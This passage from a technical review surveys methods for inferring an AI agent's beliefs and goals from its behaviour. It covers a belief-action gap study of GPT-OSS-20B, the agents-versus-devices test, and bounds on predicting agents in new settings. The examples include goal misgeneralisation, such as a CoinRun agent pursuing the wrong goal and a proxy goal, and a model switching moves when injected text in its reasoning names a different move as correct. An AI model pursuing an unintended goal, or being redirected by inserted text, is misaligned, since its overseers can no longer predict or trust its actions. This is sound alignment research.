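In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure a network's beliefs and values separately and then compare them with its actions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid like those of Arghal and colleagues, in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and recorded 3,194 decisions. Probes used the model's internal activity to estimate where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This gives a decoded belief $q(s)$, a probability for every possible state, both before and after the model reasons.

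To infer values, they assume that the model picks each move with a probability proportional to $e^{g(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state the move leads to. The value $g$ is a weighted sum of the network's average internal activity in that state, and the fitted weights are the ones that make the observed moves most likely. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, the belief-action gap is

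$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

The gap is the value the model loses by not making the best move for its decoded belief. Suppose the probes decode a 60% probability that the model is on one square and a 40% probability that it is on another. Going right is worth 2 from the first square and nothing from the second, and going up is worth 1 from either. On average, going right is worth 1.2, so a model that goes up has a gap of 0.2. Making the best move for the actual square would earn 1.6 on average, so the other 0.4 the model misses is due to uncertainty.

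The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer. In states that the probes had not been trained on, their accuracy in identifying the right square fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after.

Some of the fall in the gap may come from how it is measured, because a less certain belief can shrink the gap even if the move stays the same. If going right is better than going up by 1 from one square and worse by 1 from the other, a model that goes up has a gap of 0.8 when the probes assign 90% probability to the first square, but 0.2 when they assign 60%. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately to the moves before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not on a common scale.

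The inferred values predicted 29.2% of moves from new states before the model reasoned and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four directions would give 25%. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly, because without reasoning the model chose some directions far more than others. The network's internal activity contains enough information for much better predictions. In a separate grid with four rooms, the method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves, but 96.0% of optimal moves when fitted to those instead.

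The assigned goal may even explain the model's behaviour better than the inferred values do. Across all the points in its reasoning that Okcu and colleagues checked, the model favoured a move on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. This figure isn't strictly comparable with 45.2%, because it counts any of several equally good moves as correct. But an analyst who assumed that the model wants to reach the goal and plans well would probably have predicted its moves better than one who relied on the inferred values.

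The experiment also doesn't test whether allowing for false beliefs improves the inferred values. The value model assumes that the network knows its true state, and the decoded beliefs are used only afterwards, to calculate the gap. The experiment doesn't separate planning from values either, since $g$ may already include any amount of lookahead.

Some of the moves are poor evidence of any preference. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence stating that the second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move when the one it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70% at that point, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A value model fitted to the moves alone would treat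 the effect of such a sentence as a change in the network's goals.

### Goal-directedness and ability

A network may also have no goal to recover. Langosco and colleagues test for this by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues one of many possible goals with some random error, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule. In a small grid, they simulated a policy that goes to where the goal used to be. Its path had a probability of $e^{-14.1}$ under the first explanation and $e^{-30}$ under the second, so it counts as an agent with the wrong goal. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probabilities were $e^{-72}$ and $e^{-69}$, so it counts as a device.

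A network whose goal is a moved coin but that can't find the way to it would probably also count as a device, because the test assumes that an agent is close to optimal. Langosco and colleagues mention a version that would avoid this, but they consider it intractable to compute. It would measure how likely the path is for a network trained on each candidate reward, and so would account for the errors that training produces. That would be very close to the error model that analysts lack.

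For a network that has the right goal but the wrong map, the table compares this test with three measures from earlier experiments and proposals.

| Measure | Standard of comparison | Result for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Nearly optimal pursuit of each possible goal | Looks like a device, or like an agent with another goal |
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | The choices of an optimiser with a utility function over a chosen target | Low score for the true goal |
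| Belief-action gap | The best move for the decoded belief | Small gap, if it acts on its map |
| Gap between knowing and doing | The network's own calculation | Excluded if the calculation is wrong |

The last two account for the information the network has and what it can compute. This helps in cases like Schmied and colleagues' button task, where Gemma 2 usually calculated the right button but then pressed another, so an inability to work out the right button explains little of its failure.

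Allowing for a network's ability doesn't reveal its goal. A network that competently pursues an unintended goal would also have a small gap, because Okcu and colleagues infer the values from the same moves they then evaluate.

### What behaviour can rule out in a new setting

An analyst who can't determine a network's beliefs may still be able to say what the network won't do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent knows what each of its actions leads to in the training environment and always picks the action it expects to be best. They also assume that the analyst knows what the agent is maximising. The analyst doesn't know the agent's causal model of the world, because models that make the same predictions about the training environment can make different predictions about a new one.

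In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the new setting, every patient also takes a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients had that blood pressure naturally. Among them, A would work for everyone and B for half. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed. The system may therefore believe that A will work for anything from 40% to 100% of patients, and B for anything from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the analyst can't rule out the system choosing either treatment.

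In general, let $z$ be the new condition and $Y = 1$ mean success. If the agent learns nothing else about the patient before choosing, the analyst can rule out B in favour of A when

$$P_A(z, Y{=}1) \;>\; P_B(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_B(z)$$

The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from A, and the right side is the highest it could expect from B. If 80% of training patients had had the relevant blood pressure, A would work for at least 80% of patients and B for at most 60%, so the analyst could rule out B. The more common the new condition was in training, the more the analyst can learn from the agent's behaviour there. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, the analyst can't rule out any action, whatever the training data.

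The bounds can also allow for false beliefs and imperfect choices. In the original example, A's advantage over B could be as low as −40 percentage points. This bound falls to −55 if the agent's beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. If the agent reliably notices only large advantages, the analyst can rule out B only when A's advantage is certain to exceed some threshold. With 80% of patients at the relevant blood pressure, A is better by at least 20 points, which is not enough if the threshold is 25.

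Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy goal. If at least 90% of real successes also count as successes by the proxy, A's advantage in the original example could be as low as −64 points. This bound can never rise above zero, so it can't rule out any action. An analyst would need a stronger assumption about the proxy, for example that real failures usually count as failures by the proxy too.

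Every CoinRun training level had the coin at the end, so bounds like these would rule out nothing about a level with a moved coin. They would rule out very little even if 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, although that was enough to change what most of the agents did. The bounds are this weak because they have to cover every causal model that fits the training data, including very strange ones. Brown and Young successfully predicted preferences from training history, which suggests that trained networks generalise more regularly than those strange models would, at least in simple mazes.
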